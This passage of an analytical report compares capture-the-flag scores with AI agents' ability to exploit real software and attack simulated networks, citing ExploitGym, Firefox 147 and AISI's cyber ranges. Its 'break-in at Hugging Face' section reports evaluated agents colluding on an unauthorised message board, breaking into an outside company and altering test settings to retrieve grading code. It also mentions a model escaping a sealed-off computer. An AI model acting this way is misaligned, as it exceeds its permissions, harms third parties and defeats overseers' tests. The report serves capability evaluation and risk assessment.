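A puzzle gives the player help that a real attacker doesn't get. The player knows that a reachable flaw exists, has a flag to confirm success, and works on a small target with an intended solution. The website in the invented library challenge, for example, has only a few pages, and its designer numbered the receipts so that the player could find the flaw.

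An attacker can spend weeks on a real program that turns out to have no usable flaw. The program may also be very large. The free program-analysis tool radare2 has over a million lines of code, according to its maintainer, pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*. Many real flaws only crash the program, because no designer has made sure that they can be exploited. An attacker who gets a strange response has to work out whether it points to an exploitable flaw or an ordinary bug. Modern software also has defences, such as placing data at random positions in memory, that can stop an exploit even when the flaw is real.

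Some newer tests remove this help in stages. CyberGym and CVE-Bench use known flaws in real software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) and *ExploitBench* (Seunghyun Lee, 2026) test whether agents can turn such flaws into working exploits. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses current systems with no planted flaws.

| Test | Targets | What the agent gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
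| Cybench | 40 puzzles | A small target with a deliberate flaw | The flag |
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws | The program's code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | 34 web applications with known flaws | The running application only | Any of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files |
| ExploitGym | 898 past flaws | The code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | A flag, captured by means of that flaw |
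| ExploitBench | 41 past flaws in one browser component | The flawed version and the repair | Up to 16 graded steps towards full control |
| FrontierCyber | Current phones, databases and other systems | A starting position and a goal | A hidden flag |

### Reproducing a known flaw

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released CyberGym in June 2025. The software flaws it uses come from 188 large projects, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). An AI agent has to find each flaw in real code, but it knows that the flaw exists and roughly what it is. It can send inputs to the program to see whether they cause a crash, and it doesn't have to do anything with the crash.

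The best agents scored about 20% on CyberGym when it launched. Mythos Preview scored 83% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. These results are mostly for Level 1, the second-hardest of four levels. depthfirst argues that Level 1 is saturated, since some of the remaining failures come from faulty descriptions or marking. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its September system card for the same reason.

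In half of a related test, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), the agent gets a program's code and must produce an input that crashes it, with no description of the flaw or hint about where it is. In the other half, it must repair a flaw. In November 2026, the best of 48 entries scored 80%, and 21 scored above 71%. One of those 21 cost about five cents per task, so a very cheap model can now do well at this combination of finding and repairing flaws.

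Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, so a capable model can score low. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07%. A model that solved none of the 60 crash tasks and 46 of the 56 repair tasks would average exactly that score, so Astra may have refused every crash task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55% in its normal form and 75% under Anthropic's programme for verified security users.

CVE-Bench tests for more than crashes. Each of its 40 web applications has a known flaw that the agent must exploit to do some damage. In OpenAI's version, the agent sees neither the code nor a description of the flaw, so it has to find the flaw first. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% in February 2026, and OpenAI later retired the test.

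BountyBench also has 40 tasks. *PACEbench* (2025) classifies BountyBench as more advanced than CVE-Bench because BountyBench assesses an agent across a multi-step penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses.

### From a crash to a working exploit

ExploitGym gives the agent an input that triggers a flaw, which is the point where CyberGym stops. The agent must then use the flaw to run its own code in a part of the system it should not be able to control. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages) and 193 are in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

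A new flag in each environment proves that the agent got in. An AI judge then reads the run record to check that the agent used the flaw it was given. In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off the usual defences and gave each agent one attempt of up to two hours. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the given flaw | Still successful with defences on |
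|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on Cybench but exploited only 15 of these 898 real flaws, and none of those exploits worked against the defences. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half-hour, while Mythos Preview was still exploiting more flaws well past the second hour.

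Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17.5% of the total, but no model could reach 100%. The researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, even without defences. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited 25% to 29% of the exploitable flaws.

Some models could probably have solved more tasks if they had kept going. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer tasks, and its run records show that it often decided a flaw was unusable and stopped early. An attacker could probably compromise more targets by telling the model to continue.

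Success on real software was also expensive. GPT-5.5's attempts cost an average of $34.55 each, or about $260 per success, compared with $5.90 for the older GPT-5.2-Codex on Irregular's puzzles.

ExploitGym's score leaves out some successful attacks. It counts a flag only if the agent captured it through the flaw it was given, because the researchers want to compare models on the same flaw, but a real attacker could use any flaw that works. GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags through a different flaw, usually because it had noticed a more useful one nearby. In rarer cases, agents decided that the given flaw wouldn't work and looked for a new one, by reading the code or by running the program on many automatically generated inputs.

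ExploitBench keeps the defences on. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, and programs check each agent's progress through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first results, from May. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but few could get further. Mythos Preview took full control through 21 of the 41. No other model did so in the standard scaffold, though one did for two flaws in its developer's own scaffold.

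By September, Claude Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model, had taken full control in 222 of 410 runs, and OpenAI had reported a score of 100% for Astra.

### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same tests

The clearest comparison between puzzles and real software comes from Anthropic's April 2026 card. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tie on Cybench but not on CyberGym or a test called Firefox 147. The figures below include chart values from *Section 3*.

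| Model | Cybench | CyberGym | Firefox 147 | Firefox 147 without the two most-used flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 51% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 83% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

On CyberGym, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the flaws and Opus 4.6 reproduced 67%, a difference of about 240 flaws, so Mythos Preview failed about half as often. Anthropic later reported 74% for Opus 4.6, the figure Epoch AI uses, which would narrow the gap from 16 percentage points to nine.

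The gap on Firefox 147 is much larger. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in that version during a project with Mozilla, the browser's maker, which fixed them in Firefox 148. Anthropic then built a test from the old version. The agent gets 50 categories of crash, with examples, and must turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder.

Anthropic ran 250 trials, five for each crash category. It told the agent to start with its assigned category but let it switch to any other crash, so part of the task is choosing the most promising flaw. A full exploit scores 1, and partial control of the program scores 0.5.

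The target was only the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Anthropic had removed several of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which normally keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. An exploit that worked in this test would therefore not be enough to take over a fully protected browser.

The 15.2% and 84.0% figures include partial successes. Mythos Preview built a full exploit in 181 of its trials (72.4%). Opus 4.6 could find these flaws but rarely exploit them. In the earlier project, it had built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, so most of its 38 successes in the test were probably partial.

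Nearly all of the successful runs relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the agent started from. When Anthropic removed those flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, or about 11 trials if the total was again 250. Its overall success rate hardly changed, because it still gained partial control in most runs.

The 72.4% across 250 trials therefore mainly shows how dependably Mythos Preview finds the weakest point and exploits it, not what share of the flaws it could fully exploit. Across both versions of the test, it used four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one, and not reliably. Exploiting the weakest point dependably is still a dangerous skill, since an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

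Removing the two flaws also changed the order of the weaker models, as Sonnet 4.6 rose from 4.4% to 12.0% and overtook Opus 4.6. After reading a few run records, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the two best flaws but could not exploit them, and did better once it had to try others.

### Later models on Firefox 147

Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 has newer results on the full version of the test. It also has results on OSS-Fuzz, an internal test in which the agent must find a flaw without hints and then exploit it.

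| Model | Firefox 147, partial or full | Firefox 147, full exploit | OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | OSS-Fuzz, full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 targets |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 80.0% | 13 targets |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | At least 98.0% | 98.0% | 78.7% | 17 targets |

The three newest models are almost equally good at finding a crash in OSS-Fuzz but differ widely in how often they can exploit what they find. Opus 5 got at least partial control of Firefox slightly more often than Mythos Preview but built fewer full exploits. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model with no specific training for cyber tasks.

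Mythos 5.1 built full exploits in 245 of 250 trials, so the full version of the Firefox 147 test is nearly saturated too. The version without the two most-used flaws would probably separate the newest models better, but the September card gives no result for it.

### Current systems with no planted flaw

Unlike capture-the-flag puzzles, FrontierCyber challenges are not guaranteed to have a solution. An agent might be given a web page open on a current phone and asked to read the owner's contacts. In another, the only way in is a text message to the phone, and one model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant. Some challenges use older software with a known flaw, but Irregular marks these separately.

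Irregular fixes the goal and the starting position to compare models. It hides a flag that the agent can get only by reaching the goal, so the agent still gets clear confirmation of success. It also places markers that reveal partial progress. On one phone, the marker was an app with a unique name that a web page has no legitimate way to learn. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the contacts.

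A failure on real software is harder to interpret than one in a CTF, because nobody can say whether the agent missed a way in or there was none to find. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty in advance, revises the estimate after seeing what the models do, and judges a model on the whole set instead of on single challenges.

The test also changes as software companies repair flaws and publish the details. A model tested in September may have an easier task than one tested in June, even on the same software, because someone may have explained the flaw by then. Irregular therefore recommends comparing models only when they take the same version of the test at the same time.

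In early runs, models completed some challenges and found flaws that nobody had reported, which Irregular is disclosing to the makers. On one phone, a model combined several new flaws to reach private information. Irregular's introduction to the test does not give scores for individual models, so readers can't yet tell from it how closely FrontierCyber results follow CTF scores.

### Zero-days found by models

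A model that finds a zero-day can't have copied the answer from a write-up, because nobody has published one. Mythos Preview searched for zero-days at a user's direction, and the oldest that Anthropic reports was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In one browser, the model combined four flaws into an exploit that escaped both the browser and operating system sandboxes.

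Others have confirmed that models can find many new flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer as saying that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla found in its first evaluation with Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). The model also built 948 working exploits that give a user extra privileges on Linux.

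These numbers are hard to compare with a benchmark score because they depend on how long people searched and where. Part of Mozilla's twelvefold rise, from 22 to 271, may come from a bigger search rather than a better model. Anthropic backed its programme for defenders with up to $100 million in free model usage. The possible effect of a bigger search is one reason Epoch AI is unsure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Another is that earlier models were already very good at it.

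The results also vary greatly between programs. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. After pancake fixed the flaws that an OpenAI tool had found in radare2, Anthropic's scanner produced 372 more reports, and pancake tested them and spotted no false alarms.

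People did part of the work in most of these cases. Anthropic and its partners chose which programs to search, and Mozilla needed more than 100 developers for about two months of AI-assisted work on Firefox. pancake proposed radare2 for scanning and supplied a prompt, written with another AI model, that may have helped the scanner find obscure flaws. These results show what people can achieve with a model, which is relevant to misuse, but a CTF score usually measures what an agent can do alone.

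The zero-day used in the July break-in at Hugging Face is different because no person chose the target. Decipher reports that OpenAI's agents were taking the ExploitGym test at the time. A count of solved tasks would not have included this attack on real software.

A model can also be dangerous without finding any zero-days. Mozilla publishes the code of some repairs before Firefox users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to study and exploit the flaw. Jaeho Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the downloadable model GLM 5.3 could turn such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An earlier version, GLM-5.1, had exploited only four of ExploitGym's 898 flaws that spring.

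### Memorised solutions to real flaws

Like CTFs, tests built from past flaws can suffer from training contamination. The fix and a description of the flaw are usually public, and sometimes a complete exploit is too. ExploitGym is partly protected because most of its flaws have no published exploit, and the judge is supposed to reject an agent that reproduces a published exploit. The risk is greater for the kernel flaws from a Google contest, whose entrants published full exploits and detailed explanations.

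Contamination could also affect the later Firefox 147 results. Mythos Preview's training data ended by January 2026, and Mozilla's AI-assisted work on the browser began in February, so the model had probably not seen the repairs. Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, well after Mozilla made the repairs, so some of the rise from 72.4% to 98.0% may be due to the model having seen them in training.

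At least one of Mythos Preview's exploits in ExploitBench probably did not come from memorized examples. Published exploits for the same V8 flaw worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee had discussed the model's approach privately with someone who wrote an existing exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique.

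Cheng and colleagues ruled out memorised solutions in a test of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They used 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model they tested. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in a simulation, with up to eight attempts at each, and would have stolen $35 million. However, 12 contracts is a small sample.

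### How closely the scores rise together

Models that do better on CTFs generally do better on real software. Among the four Anthropic models in the April card, no model beat another on CyberGym that had scored higher on Cybench. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But four models from one company are very little evidence. Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so the two scores can rise together even if they measure quite different skills.

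Cybench scores differ most clearly from scores on real software when the agent has to build an exploit. On Firefox 147, for example, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fell far behind despite near-perfect Cybench scores. Solving Cybench's 40 puzzles evidently does not require the long, careful work of turning a crash into control of a large program. CyberGym doesn't require it either, which may be why its scores follow Cybench scores more closely.

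CTF scores may also miss differences between models that both score below the maximum. GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos Preview had almost the same score on AISI's expert-level CTFs, at about 70%. In ExploitGym, the released version of Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. With the defences on, Mythos Preview exploited more than twice as many as GPT-5.5. Some of that gap comes from improvements between the two versions of Mythos Preview, so not all of it is a difference that the CTFs missed.

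The strongest models succeed against current software, so they have not learned only to solve puzzles. At least part of the rise in CTF scores came with a real gain in hacking ability, but it is hard to tell from the scores how large that gain is. Of two models that scored 100% on Cybench, one produced 45 working exploits on ExploitGym with its defences on, and the other produced none.

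## Whether puzzle scores predict attacks on whole networks

An exploit against one program usually gives an attacker control of one machine, and the files worth stealing are often on another. For example, a criminal who wants a drug company's unpublished research has to find out which of its machines she can reach and break into one of them. She searches that machine for passwords, uses them to log in to a second machine, and repeats this until she reaches the research database. Security researchers call this spread from machine to machine lateral movement. She then has to copy the data out, and she has to do all of this without setting off an alarm.

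Attacking a whole network is harder than solving a series of separate puzzles because one failed step can end the attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, which would be an excellent CTF score. If any failure ends the attack, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.9^32, or about 3%. If the agent instead notices each failure and gets a second try with the same odds, it succeeds at each step 99% of the time and finishes the attack about 72% of the time.

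When defenders are monitoring a network, each retry makes an agent more likely to be noticed. If each action has a 2% chance of alerting them, the agent has a 52% chance of staying unnoticed through 32 actions, but only a 2% chance through 200. In a CTF, the only downside of the extra 168 actions would be the tokens they use.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they must order the tasks, choose between branches or fix errors they caused. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk of real operations. Its reasoning seems to support the opposite conclusion, since a test that misses these failures should make a model look more dangerous than it is.

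### How a cyber range works

Evaluators test these skills together in a cyber range, a small network built for the test. They place the agent on or near the network and set a goal, such as stealing a file or disrupting equipment. The ranges used for the external tests in Anthropic's April 2026 card contain weaknesses common in real companies, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The agent has to find a series of these weaknesses on different machines and use them in a workable order. Because agents often get stuck partway, testers usually count completed steps as well as finished attacks.

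Ranges often have nobody defending them. AISI acknowledges that its first ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert, so an agent could try every password it found on every machine. Success on such a range shows that the agent can find its way through a network, but not that it can do so unnoticed. RAND therefore wants tests to include active defenders, and warns that ranges full of passive, vulnerable machines may soon be saturated too.

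Even without defenders, a range can separate models that CTFs cannot, as OpenAI's range did with GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network in which the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones and requires some reverse engineering as well as stolen passwords and lateral movement. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

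AISI had already tested seven models on the range for *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. None of the models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, finished the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first success. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, an early version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

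AISI repeated the test in May with a newer version of Mythos Preview and also published a result for GPT-5.5. The CTF scores in the table are for AISI's expert-level tasks, as reported by gentic.news.

| Model | Expert CTFs | The Last Ones, completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |

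Some of these figures differ between reports. AISI's April post gives Mythos Preview 73% on expert CTFs, and gentic.news lists two completed attempts for GPT-5.5, while AISI's May update lists three. Whichever figures are used, the model that solved about half of the expert CTFs never finished the range, while the two that solved about 70% sometimes did.

Australia's cyber security agency (ACSC 2026) draws a different lesson from AISI's April results. It says Mythos Preview was the first model to chain individual tasks into a complete intrusion, though it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves. Both readings can be true, because small improvements add up over a long attack. If a model's success rate per step rises from 93% to 97%, its chance of completing 32 steps in a row rises from 10% to 38%. A four-point rise in a CTF score near the top of the scale can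 therefore correspond to a large change in what the model can do to a network.

The rise from three completed attempts to six is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. AISI's second range provides better evidence, since only the newer version completed it.

In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Anthropic's card reports that the early version could escape from a sealed-off computer by using known flaws or configuration errors, but found no new way out when testers had set the computer up properly and installed recent updates.

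### The industrial-control range

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it, although Anthropic reported that the model had scored 100% on Cybench.

Two details complicate the conclusion that a perfect CTF score is not enough. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of the range, so AISI says the failure does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI had also tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's Cybench score was for the final one. The newer version that AISI tested in May completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

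Opus 4.6 is a cleaner example. It too has a perfect Cybench score, and on average it got only halfway through The Last Ones.

The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty, since Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack before it finished a seven-step one. An agent that cannot do one of the steps cannot finish the attack, however good it is at the others, so multiplying equal chances for each step, as I did, would badly overestimate its success.

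### Zero Energy

In May, AISI still said its evidence could not show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's next cyber range, Zero Energy, provides some of that evidence.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate sections for office work, management and research. It encrypts or signs its internal traffic and reserves a workstation for administrators, and its machines run software that detects and blocks attacks.

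AISI also removed one of the main advantages that puzzles give a player, a guaranteed solution. The designers of The Last Ones built a route into it, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy. The agent started on a machine connected to the network, with no account on the network. Its goal was to take administrative control of the research section, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

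| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. The five hours in the title of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) is presumably the time of its fastest run, since the median was about three times as long.

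According to AISI's technical report, the agents applied known techniques but also formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of work on its earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The protective software worked automatically, but no security team or AI system investigated its alerts. The median run lasted 15 or 43 hours, so a real team would have had plenty of time to notice something. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons,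 and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have completed that first stage.

The effect of the network's small size on the difficulty is less clear. Zero Energy has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, which most companies have. Old machines would give an attacker more ways in, while cloud services would require different techniques. AISI notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

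The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urging organisations to review their risk assessments. CTF scores would have given the NCSC little reason to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 96.7% on OpenAI's hardest CTF set, but it failed every run on Zero Energy.

### Single tasks and long operations

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on both single tasks and multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

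| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

On single network attacks, Sol scored only six points below Astra, and both were near the maximum. On the scenarios, Astra succeeded more than twice as often as Sol. A tester with only the single-task results would have known that Astra was better, but not how much the difference mattered in a long operation.

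The two models were almost equally good at avoiding detection, and neither was near the top of the scale. Nobody followed up the alerts in the Zero Energy range, so Astra's advantage over Sol might be smaller against a company with a vigilant security team.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During the ExploitGym test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had not agreed to take part.

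METR investigated the incident independently and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI also reported, in an account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, where they changed test settings and retrieved private grading code.

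RAND had seen a simpler form of this cooperation in its own tests. One model used the progress another model had already made against a target, which saved time and money.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can carry an attack across several real systems, including some belonging to a company with its own defences. It also suggests that such an attack does not require the best model, since OpenAI says that Astra was not involved.

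The incident is much weaker evidence about how often such an attack would succeed. A benchmark score is based on a known number of attempts, but nobody knows how many agents in other tests had a similar opportunity and failed or never tried. The chance that at least one agent succeeds also rises with the size of the group. If each of 700 agents had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way in, at least one would succeed about half the time. Neither a CTF score for a single agent nor a range that tests one agent at a time would show this effect.

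AISI's own incident that summer occurred in 10 of 122 runs, but that figure counts the agents' attempts, not successful break-ins. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests afterwards and has since added real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group attacked about thirty targets and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions.

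Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, about two weeks before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 60% on Cybench. The attackers had therefore started with an earlier model, probably one with a lower score. A model directed by skilled people evidently does not need a near-perfect CTF score to be useful in attacks on real networks.

The campaign does not show that Claude could have carried out the attacks alone, because an unsupervised agent might have failed where people chose the targets or checked its work. It also does not show how much Claude helped, because nobody knows how many of the thirty organisations the same group would have broken into without it.

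The thirty targets all belong to one campaign, so they can't serve as the denominator for a general success rate. Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects on its own models, and it may have missed groups that failed early as well as the most careful ones.

### Whether a high CTF score is necessary or sufficient

A model can score high on CTFs and still fail to complete a cyber range. Opus 4.6 solved all of the Cybench tasks but did not finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well on a harder CTF set but never solved Zero Energy.

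The 2025 campaign shows that a skilled group using a model as a helper doesn't need the model to have a high CTF score. For an agent working alone, the evidence is thinner but suggests that a high score is close to necessary. In AISI's April and May tests, the models that finished The Last Ones had solved about 70% of AISI's expert CTFs, and no model with a much lower score finished it.

A later result suggests that an agent can get through a weakly defended network without being able to write advanced exploits, because reused passwords and configuration errors may be enough. Kimi K3, a model whose developer has since released its weights, completed a simulated network attack in tests by government agencies. TechInformed reports that it did not gain full control through any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, while the best comparison models did so through 20 on average. The agencies ran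 only some of their tests on Kimi K3, so it is unclear how well it would have done on expert CTFs.

A low CTF score is some evidence that an agent could not take over a network by itself, provided the testers gave it good tools and a large budget. It is much weaker evidence of what a model could do with skilled people, or what hundreds of agents could do together.
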